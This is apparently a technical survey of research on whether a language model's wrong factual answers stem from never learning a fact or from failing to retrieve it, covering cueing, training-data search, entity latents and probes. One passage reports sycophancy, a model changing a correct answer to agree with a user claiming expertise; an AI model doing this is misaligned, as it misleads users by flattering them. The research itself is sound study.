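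Training experiments suggest that models often store the two directions of a fact separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on invented facts, most of them in both directions, but held back the reverse of some. After standard next-token training, the models answered almost none of the reversed test questions correctly. They did better when trained to predict hidden words. On facts about fictional celebrities, Gemma 3 4B then answered 45% correctly, and BERT-Large, an older model that reads text in both directions, answered 86%. Both scores fell to zero when the hidden words never included the thing named first.

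Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that, in the models that had learned to answer in reverse, the activations for a fact and for its reverse stayed far apart. With one training method, a simple classifier could not tell these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts or pairs with the same relation. With the other, the pairs it could not tell them from were mainly facts about the same thing. The distances were compared for only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link between the two directions is possible.

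Changing the training data can reduce reversal failures. Ma and colleagues raised a one-billion-parameter model's score on reversals from near zero to 50% this way. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that the failures mostly disappear when models see facts in both orders.

If a model was trained on a fact stated in only one order, a wrong answer to the reverse question may be closer to ignorance than to retrieval failure, because its parameters may not encode the link in that direction. Training text probably states many well-known facts in both orders, and retrieval failure is more plausible for those. WikiProfile cannot separate the two cases because the answer in both of its passage tasks is the thing named second.

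Multiple-choice scores can also mislead when they are compared with recall scores for different facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on a specialist domain, a model's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. This is consistent with the model keeping the facts but getting worse at recalling them. It doesn't show that the model could still recognise the answers it had stopped giving, because the multiple-choice benchmarks cover different facts from TriviaQA.

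### What does thinking add?

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for these gains. Thinking might make answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right by chance. It might also let the model infer the fact from other facts, or help it find a fact it has stored.

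More varied responses cannot be the main reason thinking helps models trained to reason, because thinking made their right answers more consistent across the eight responses. In most of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, right answers became less consistent. It is harder to tell whether thinking helps through inference or recall. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts for which a model had failed the passage tasks, against 40 to 65% of the encoded facts. We would expect this gap if thinking brings out stored facts, but a model that has not stored a fact may also know too little about the subject to infer it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

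To study how thinking helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a checked subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, so some of the gain comes from extra computation alone. Since the repeated sentence contains no information about the answer, this is fairly good evidence that the model already held something useful.

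The content of the reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking when they sampled many answers per question. The facts also helped far more than meaningless text of similar length.

One example shows why recovery is hard to interpret. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when given the list with Birendra left out. The model must have stored Birendra's name and probably that he ruled Nepal, but it may not have stored that he was the tenth king, because it could have counted. In that case, the original error was a failure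 to work out the answer from stored facts, which is similar to retrieval failure but not the same.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

A tester can give a much smaller hint than a passage. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) introduced First-Token Cueing, in which the tester writes only the gold answer's opening token and the model has to complete the reply from there. They tested 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters on three English question sets, excluding questions whose gold answer is a single token.

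The cue corrected 22 to 49% of errors, depending on the model, and 40 to 50% for all but the three weakest models. It also made some right answers wrong, about 5% for the larger models and 37% for the smallest.

Other first tokens did not help. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by an average of 23 points. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the correct one raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. In the smaller Llama model, the neutral opening "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than a point.

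These controls show that the right token matters, but not that the model had stored the answer. A wrong token steers the model towards a wrong answer, so accuracy should fall whether or not the model knows the fact. The right token rules out every answer that begins differently:

P(answer | first token) = P(answer) / P(all answers with that first token)

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 80%, Melbourne 17%, Canberra 2% and Cairns 1%, and that the first token of "Canberra" is "C". Giving the model "C" as a cue rules out Sydney and Melbourne, which raises Canberra's probability to 2/3. The same cue raises the success rate of an ignorant model from 20% to 100% if it guesses evenly among five cities and only Canberra begins with C. A corrected answer therefore shows that the right answer is the most probable of those with that beginning, which can also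 be true of an ignorant model when few plausible answers share the beginning.

The size of the gain partly fits this explanation. Longer first tokens, which reveal more of the answer, helped more. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the cue raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 22 points for the same questions in English.

Sok and colleagues looked for separate evidence that the model had stored the facts by sampling 16 answers with reasoning to each question, without a cue. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of the 16 answers was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. The figure was still 44% for errors that the cue had not corrected, so a failed cue is poor evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

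They present this as Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding, but Calderon and colleagues give the model the original passage and don't let it think. A model can also pass with one right answer in 16, which it could get by guessing. Answers that are easy to guess will tend to pass both tests, so some of the overlap would appear even without stored facts.

### Does the model treat the right beginning differently?

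Sok and colleagues designed another control, the crossed cue, to separate stored knowledge from the information in the hint. They used only questions for which the correct answer's first token was not among the model's likely first tokens. They paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place, and cued each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's. For the question about the host of the 1900 Olympics, this would mean comparing "P" for Paris with, say, "L" for London. In the main analysis, neither token was more than about 2.7 times as probable as the other before the cue.

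Both cues usually changed the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the right cue changed it for 74% of questions and the wrong cue for 78%. A change of answer after a cue is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model knows the fact. However, the four models tested continued the right beginning more confidently (with lower average entropy) than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of questions, where chance would give 50%.

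This is the study's best evidence that the cue brings out something the model has learned, but it is much weaker evidence about any single question. We would see a rate of 67% if the model always favoured the right beginning for a third of the questions and chose at random for the rest. The model may also have learned only part of the fact. If it associates Paris with the Olympics more strongly than London, it could continue "P" more confidently without having learned which city hosted the 1900 Games.

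A model also can't easily find the right beginning by itself. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try all 36 letters and digits as the start of each answer. At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64% of the questions, but choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. The model usually continued its own wrong beginning more confidently than the right one.

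## How can one show that the fact was never learned?

Failing to elicit a fact with rewordings, cues and passages never proves that the model lacks it. The most direct evidence of ignorance comes from the model's training text. If that text neither stated nor implied the fact, the model cannot have learned it.

### Searching the training text

Outsiders can rarely make this check, because most developers keep their training data secret even when they release a model's parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, however, has made the training data for its OLMo models public. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo response with all 4.6 trillion tokens of the model's training data in about 4.5 seconds.

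OLMoTrace builds on infini-gram, a search engine that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other, so the program can find and count them without reading the whole collection. OLMoTrace finds the stretches of a response that match the training data word for word, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

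OLMoTrace starts from what the model wrote, so it can show where a wrong answer may have come from, but not whether the training data contained the right one. To test for ignorance, the tester has to search the data for the right answer, which infini-gram also allows.

Failing to find one particular sentence in the training data is weak evidence that the fact is missing from it. A document that mentions "Canberra, the Australian capital" will not match a search for "the capital of Australia is Canberra". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports the same problem with code. Renaming a program's variables breaks the match at each new name, leaving OLMoTrace with short fragments that many documents share.

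A looser method is to search for documents that mention both the subject and the answer. *HALoGEN* (2025) used such searches to sort errors by whether the training data contained the correct fact (A), the false one or something easily mistaken for it (B), or neither (C). When Llama models named the wrong university for a senator, the right one was often in the data. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

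Only OLMo's training data were public, so for the Llama models the researchers searched C4, a public collection of web pages. A fact in C4 was probably in Llama's training data too, but a fact missing from C4 could have been in the rest of that data. Finding a fact in a stand-in collection is therefore evidence against ignorance, but failing to find it there can hardly establish that the model never learned it.

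Even the right collection may imply a fact without stating it, as *HALoGEN* acknowledges. For example, a text could list Nepal's kings in order without calling Birendra the tenth.

A search of the training data is most convincing when the subject's name never appears. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses infini-gram to pick such names that also resemble the names of real, known entities. A model has had no chance to learn anything about these entities, unless the training data mention them under another name or spelling.

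Finding the fact in the training data is weaker evidence about what the model learned than failing to find it after a thorough search, because models don't retain everything they are trained on. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled training runs that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 could hold about 64 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every 70 tokens of its training data. Much of that text is repetitive or contains no facts, so the estimate doesn't show that the model failed to store any particular fact. But a fact that appears in only one document could easily be missing from the parameters.

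### Questions with answers the model cannot have learned

A tester can't search a closed model's training data but can ask the model about things that were certainly not in it, such as invented people or events after training ended. These questions are controls that show how often a test indicates knowledge when there is none. They give no direct evidence about the disputed answer.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a set of 3,000 questions that could serve this purpose. A quarter are about invented people, places, organisations, concepts or works, and a quarter are about events after the model's cutoff date. Another quarter ask for real but very obscure facts, and the rest ask for a value that the researchers removed from a document in the prompt.

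Fourteen models tested in August 2026 gave correct answers without hedging to 4.8% of the questions about events after their training cutoffs and 23.6% of the questions about obscure facts. A fact's obscurity therefore doesn't reliably show that a model never learned it. The correct answers about later events were presumably mostly good guesses, though a cutoff date could also be wrong.

Questions about events after the training cutoff can be used to measure how often a cue or repeated sampling would produce the right answer by luck. Invented people are unsuitable for this because questions about, say, their birthplaces have no correct answer. They are better suited to testing whether a supposed sign of familiarity appears for names the model has never seen.

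Suppose that a first-token cue corrects 45% of a model's ordinary errors, but also 20% of its errors about later events whose answers are equally easy to guess. If the cue always worked for stored facts, the share k of ordinary errors that involve stored facts would satisfy:

0.45 = k + 0.20 × (1 − k)

This gives a k of about 31%. If the cue sometimes fails for stored facts, k must be larger, so ignorance accounts for at most 69% of the errors.

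To interpret a single failed cue, the tester also needs to know how often the cue works for facts that the model holds but failed to give. If it works for 90% of them, a failure multiplies the odds of ignorance by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. If it works for only half, a failure multiplies the odds by 1.6. Few studies have measured this second rate, because doing so requires wrong answers about facts that the model is known to have stored.

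Invented names are also flawed controls because they may look invented, so a test that works on them may partly be detecting odd strings of letters. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared invented athletes with real but obscure ones in four Polish models, which should know very little about either group. A measure of how widely activity was spread across a layer's units still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found that the vectors for unknown names differ in length from those for known names even before the first layer processes them.

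One can ask the model whether it knows the fact, but an admission of ignorance is only as reliable as the process inside the model that produces it. On Şenol and colleagues' questions, GPT-4o mini declined or hedged 27.5% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku 86%. A gap that large probably reflects how the developers trained the models to handle doubt as well as what the models know.

### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

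Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for that process with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a residual-stream vector into a few components from a large dictionary. These components, called latents, often correspond to recognisable concepts.

"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and it dropped the cases in between. At the last token of the name, one latent was active mainly for known entities of all four types and another mainly for unknown ones. The second latent responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but not to "LeBron James".

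Adding the unknown-entity latent to the residual stream made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Adding the known-entity latent made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, suggest how such signals combine:

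1. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features that strengthen this default. Asked what sport Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find such a person.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

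When the experimenters artificially activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. The model made a similar mistake without any intervention when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and this was apparently enough to switch off the refusal, so the model gave a plausible guess.

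Suppressing those features made the model decline to answer. This result explains why the model gave an answer, but not why the answer was wrong. The model's parameters might contain the title of a paper Karpathy did write, in which case the error was a retrieval failure.

The experimenters had to push the features well beyond their usual strength to get these effects, so the account may be incomplete. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) set Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B to a high value that still occurs naturally. The model declined only 1.5 percentage points more questions, which is within the margin of error. A value far above the natural range added 12 points.

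They also replaced the latent's values on questions about known entities with its values from matched questions about unknown ones. This reproduced about 12% of the usual difference in how often the model declined, which was again not clearly distinguishable from zero. The latent correlates with unfamiliarity, but it is probably not the main cause of the model declining.

The unknown-entity latent could still be useful for diagnosis if it reliably indicated ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoff. The latent was active for 53% of them in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama-3.1-8B. The known-entity latent was wrongly active for 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. Some titles may have matched older songs, but a tester relying on the unknown-entity latent in Gemma would have missed nearly half of the new ones.

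There are two further reasons not to infer ignorance from an active unknown-entity latent. Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent using entities about which the model had answered every question wrongly, and some of those errors may have been retrieval failures. The latent may also cause such failures. Adding it reduced later heads' attention to the entity's name, even for known entities, and those heads normally fetch the entity's attributes. If the latent becomes active by mistake, it could block a fact the model holds.

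### A familiar name is not a known fact

Diagnosing ignorance requires evidence about a particular fact, but a familiarity signal concerns only the name. Brzezinka measured both familiarity and knowledge in the four Polish Bielik models. The familiarity test used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, to tell famous athletes from invented ones. To test knowledge, Brzezinka asked the models who each of 42 famous athletes was and counted an athlete as correctly described only if all five sampled answers passed.

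| Model size | Famous or invented? (probe AUROC) | Correct, strict marking | Correct, lenient marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but it rarely described the athletes without error. The strict marking exaggerates the problem, since some answers failed only because they were cut short. Still, the small models usually identified the right person and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. They also almost never used the familiarity signal to hold back. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models declined twice and hedged once.

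A model's recognising Lewandowski is little evidence that it has learned which titles he won. Failing to recognise a name is more informative, because a model that has never encountered a person is unlikely to have learned anything about them. But the model may have learned about the same entity under another name. Che and Li asked questions about 500 entities, using a common name and then a rare one for each, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for the same video game. With the common name, accuracy was 11 points higher and the known-entity latent was more active. So for some of the rare names, the model seemed unfamiliar with an entity whose facts it could recall under the common name.

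### Text that a model can recite but not use

The only way to be certain of what a model has read is to write its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this with 100,000 invented people in *Physics of Language Models*, in an earlier part of the series that includes the capacity estimate. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, and the employer determined the city where the person worked. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, and the facts always came in the same order. One biography begins with Anya Briar Forger's name and birth date, then continues, "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ."

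Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested whether the models could answer the same kinds of questions about the other half. Because the attributes were random, a model could not work out Anya's birthplace from anything else and would rarely guess it correctly.

The models could continue the biographies word for word, but their accuracy on questions about the second half was close to zero. Larger models, longer training and different settings for the question training did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose sharply when the original training data contained several differently worded biographies of each person, or varied the order of the sentences.

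Probes suggested why. After training on varied biographies, a model's activations at the person's name already contained nearly all the attributes, whereas training on a single fixed biography spread the information over other words in the text. A model trained this way could produce "Princeton" after the sentences that normally came before it, but not when a question gave only the name "Anya Briar Forger".

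Since the parameters contain Anya's birthplace, this is retrieval failure and not ignorance, but it is an extreme case. No ordinary question gets the model to state the birthplace, even after the model has been trained on questions about thousands of other people. One could also argue that the model learned a sequence of words and not the fact. The original-passage test that Calderon and colleagues use would count the birthplace as encoded, while a tester who tried only questions would report ignorance. As with ignorance, the practical remedy is to train the model again on better data. In such cases, reporting which tests the model passed is more informative than insisting on one label.

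The experiments used models with at most 682 million parameters and very uniform text. Allen-Zhu and Li cite later work that found the same effect in Llama-7B. The training data of large models contains well-known facts in many different wordings, so these models' unreachable facts are more likely to be ones that appeared in a single document or in many identical copies. A tester who counts matches with infini-gram should therefore count different wordings separately from copies.

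Even that count may not show whether the model can recall the fact when asked. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, models answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, though each of those people still had only one biography. Adding varied biographies of some people also made facts about others easier to recall, even though the text about the others was unchanged. A search for Anya would find the same six sentences whether or not the model could answer a question about where she was born.

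## Can a probe find a fact that the model does not say?

Resampling, rewording and cueing all judge a model by what it writes, so they can miss a fact that never reaches the output. A probe might find it, because it reads the model's internal activations. To train one, the tester collects questions with right and wrong answers. The model processes each question followed by one of the answers, as if it had written that answer itself, and the tester records the residual-stream vector h at some layer. The simplest kind of probe then computes

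p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the estimated chance that the answer is right. Training adjusts the weights w (one for each number in h) and the constant b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

### Keeping the answers out of the probe

A probe for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 weights, enough to memorise some answers. If the training pairs mark Canberra as Australia's capital, the probe may accept "Canberra" later even if the model never learned the fact. The test must therefore use facts absent from the probe's training data. *Inside-Out*, the 2025 study that measures knowledge by ranking answers, removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, it also made sure that no one asked about in training was the answer to a test question, and that no one asked about in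 the test was the answer to a training question. Otherwise the probe could learn of a marriage from a question about one spouse and use it to answer a test question about the other.

The choice of wrong answers also affects what the probe learns. If testers invent them, the model will often assign them low probability, and the probe may learn to detect improbable answers instead of false ones. If testers collect the model's own answers to many questions, most of the right ones will come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to tell these two kinds of question apart, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question, such as Canberra and Sydney for the capital of Australia.

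*Inside-Out* therefore trained its probe only on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. It paired each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled at temperature 2. The wrong answer is still usually less probable, so the probe could learn something from probability alone, and it is important to compare the probe with the model's own probabilities.

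### Scoring the answers to one question

*Inside-Out* measures knowledge of a fact by comparing every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

K depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. The study tried three: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score is the probe's p. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

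Suppose a tester compares five candidates for Australia's capital and gets these (invented) scores:

| City | Probability that the model writes it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Canberra | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Brisbane | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Pairing the right answer with each of the four wrong ones gives four pairs. The model gives Canberra a higher probability than Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth but a lower one than Sydney, so K is 3/4 for the model's probabilities. K is 1 for the probe, which scores Canberra above all four.

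K works like an AUROC for a single question, so a probe can't raise it by detecting which questions are hard. But K depends on the list of candidates. Adding ten obscure towns to which the model gives very low probability would raise the first K from 0.75 to 13/14, or 0.93, without any change in the model. A probe that ranked the five cities at random would put Canberra first one time in five. *Inside-Out* excludes capitals because they are too easy to guess. It also defines hidden knowledge as an average over many facts, so the gap in this one example would not establish hidden knowledge.

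### What 1,000 samples missed

The study used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered every question 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model marked the answers. For 64% of questions, the gold answer was missing from the samples, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

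The probe's average K beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct, and this worked well enough with Llama to explain the small gap there.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Luck probably does not explain most of these cases, because the marriage questions had, on average, more than 200 different wrong answers each. But some questions will have had far fewer, and on those the probe is more likely to have ranked the gold answer first by chance.

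One of the study's examples is less convincing. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The gold answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the samples. The probe ranked both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers, so K was 1, compared with 0.375 for the model's own probabilities. But the word "Volvo" is in the question, and a probe that gave higher scores to answers containing words from the question would produce the same ranking. The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.47, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have ruled out every candidate.

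The probe was of limited use for finding answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer to sets of samples that lacked it, but that requires already knowing the answer.

### Recall or recognition?

In the most striking cases, the tester supplied the answer. When a model processes "Canberra" after the question, its layers can add whatever it has learned about Canberra, such as that the Australian parliament sits there. The probe reads a vector that draws on both the question and the answer. A high score could therefore come from a model that has learned only the link from Canberra to Australia, not the link from Australia to Canberra. Multiple-choice questions can similarly let a model work backwards from the options.

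If the probe ranks the correct answer first, this is therefore evidence that the model can recognise it. This is still evidence against ignorance, because a probe that was not trained on the fact has to get its information from the model. But that information may be less than the whole fact. If the model has learned only that Umberto I was king of Italy, the probe could favour an Italian princess as his wife. Sampling the wrong answers from the same model reduces this problem, since they will often be plausible for the same reason.

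Recognition doesn't show that the right answer was available while the model was producing the wrong one. To show that, a probe must read the activations before any answer appears. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes, trained on invented biographies, read a person's attributes from the activations at the person's name. This works for attributes such as birth city, because many people share each value and the probe can learn to predict it. It is much harder for spouses, because a classifier can't learn to predict names that never appear in its training data.

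### How much is already in the output?

Even when a probe succeeds, the model's output probabilities may be nearly as informative. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a set of premises. The model answered yes every time, although only half of the conclusions followed. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

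The apparently hidden knowledge was also present in the model's output, because the difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The logit for "yes" was higher in every case, but by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the threshold between yes and no raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logits.

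A constant bias towards yes cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. However, a better external score might close the gap. The study's definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the external scores involved no training.

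Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, also trained the external detector. They gave it the text of the answer, its token probabilities, the agreement between samples and other visible information, then measured how much adding the activations improved it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the activations raised the AUROC by 0.004 on the task of spotting invented catalogue numbers for security flaws and attack techniques, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, even when the detector had the full response. The first task left little room for improvement, since the catalogue number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for the other model they tested.

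Some of what a probe detects isn't specific to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. A probe on another model's activations did about as well as one on the model's own for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe could do well by learning which questions are hard. On questions where the models differed, a probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The advantage for facts grew in the later layers, as we would expect if it comes from the model's own recall.

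None of these experiments ranks several answers to the same factual question, so they do not refute the gap in K. But they do mean that a probe's high AUROC, reported without such comparisons, is poor evidence that a model encodes correct answers it does not output.

### Errors that resemble correct recall

The strongest objection to probes is the conclusion of Cheang and colleagues that activations mostly track recall and not truth. It rests on their comparison of associated errors, in which blocking attention from the subject changes the output more than it does for the average correct answer, with unassociated errors, in which it doesn't. They measured the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

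JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

Here P and Q are the output probabilities before and after blocking, and KL(P‖M) is the average of ln(P/M), weighted by P. The divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and at most ln 2, about 0.69.

A large divergence means the answer depended heavily on the subject, so the method partly guarantees that associated errors resemble correct answers in how they use attention. Cheang and colleagues therefore looked for other similarities. In Llama-3-8B, the subject's vector was about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% shorter for unassociated errors. Each well-known subject also pushed the last token's vector in its own direction. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between these last-token vectors (1 means the same direction) had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors.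 It was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors, because their vectors mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

A probe can learn to recognise that cluster of similar vectors, but associated errors form no cluster of their own. This would explain why even the best detector, a probe on the last token, had an AUROC of only 0.69 for Llama's associated errors, compared with 0.93 for the unassociated ones. Using the probability of the answer instead of a probe was no better than guessing for associated errors.

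Training a model to decline questions gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. When they trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. The first model also declined 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished associated errors from correct answers.

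Wang and colleagues, who created false links by inventing people, found the same weakness in deployed models. Every error detector they tried performed worse when the things named in a question and its answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia. On the questions with the strongest links, most detectors barely beat guessing.

An AUROC of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the activations differ at least somewhat between associated errors and correct answers. Cheang and colleagues also compared answers to different questions, whereas K compares answers to the same question. But a probe might score candidates by how strongly the model links them to the subject, and it would then prefer Sydney to Canberra. *Inside-Out* does not separate associated from unassociated errors, so its results cannot show whether the gap in K holds for errors like Sydney.

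### Typos, translations and flattery

A model may have stored a fact even if the probe doesn't favour the right answer. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained over 2,000 probes on ten models to separate true statements from false ones. They added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements into French and Spanish, and trained new probes for each version. On simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. Performance fell as the text became less probable under the model.

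The probe's accuracy also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in their ordinary form. A probe can therefore fail on a fact that the model can state, so a probe's failure is only weak evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

A probe trained on one kind of falsehood may also miss another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 for sycophancy, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert.

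A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together detected sycophancy well, so the activations did contain the missing information. Chat training seems to be part of the problem, because probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 for sycophancy before it and 0.62 after. A tester who suspects that a user's opinion suppressed the right answer would therefore need a probe trained on examples of sycophancy.

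Even a probe that works in every setting may detect something the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues moved the activations along the direction that best separated true from false across all the settings, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly. Moving them along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it.

### Can a probe identify the cause?

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones does not show why the wrong ones are wrong. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues built a classifier to tell apart correct answers, errors despite knowledge (HK+) and errors without knowledge (HK−). It used the activations at the last token of the answer, with up to 1,000 examples of each class. Under the milder prompts, it was right only about half the time.

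The classifier's label is weak evidence about a single error. Suppose the classifier is right half the time for every label and splits its mistakes evenly. It then gives the HK+ label to 50% of HK+ errors and 25% of HK− errors, a likelihood ratio of 2. About 10% of Llama's labelled errors on TriviaQA under the Truthful prompt were HK+, so an HK+ label from the classifier would raise that probability only to about 19%. It rose to 58% when the model corrected its answer after a simple request to be factual.

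The classifier may detect something more general than the wording of one prompt. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to separate HK+ errors from correct answers under Snowballing, then tested it on the Alice-Bob story. At a middle layer, its accuracy was on average only about 5 points lower than that of a classifier trained on the story itself.

The main difficulty is that neither HK+ nor HK− corresponds to a single diagnosis, and better classifiers would not change that. Even a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would only predict how the model had answered when asked six times, which the tester can find out by asking the model.

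Comparing a probe with the logits avoids these labels. Villuri and colleagues use the comparison to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than guessing:

- If the logits separate true from false well, the information reaches the output and a badly placed threshold hides it.
- If only the probe separates them, the information is in the activations but the output step does not pick it up.
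- If neither does, the probe has found nothing for the output to lose.

They found the last pattern when they asked the smallest Qwen3 model to check where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid. The AUROC was 0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the logits. With two or three moves, it was 0.70 for the probe and 0.59 for the logits, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer without expressing it.

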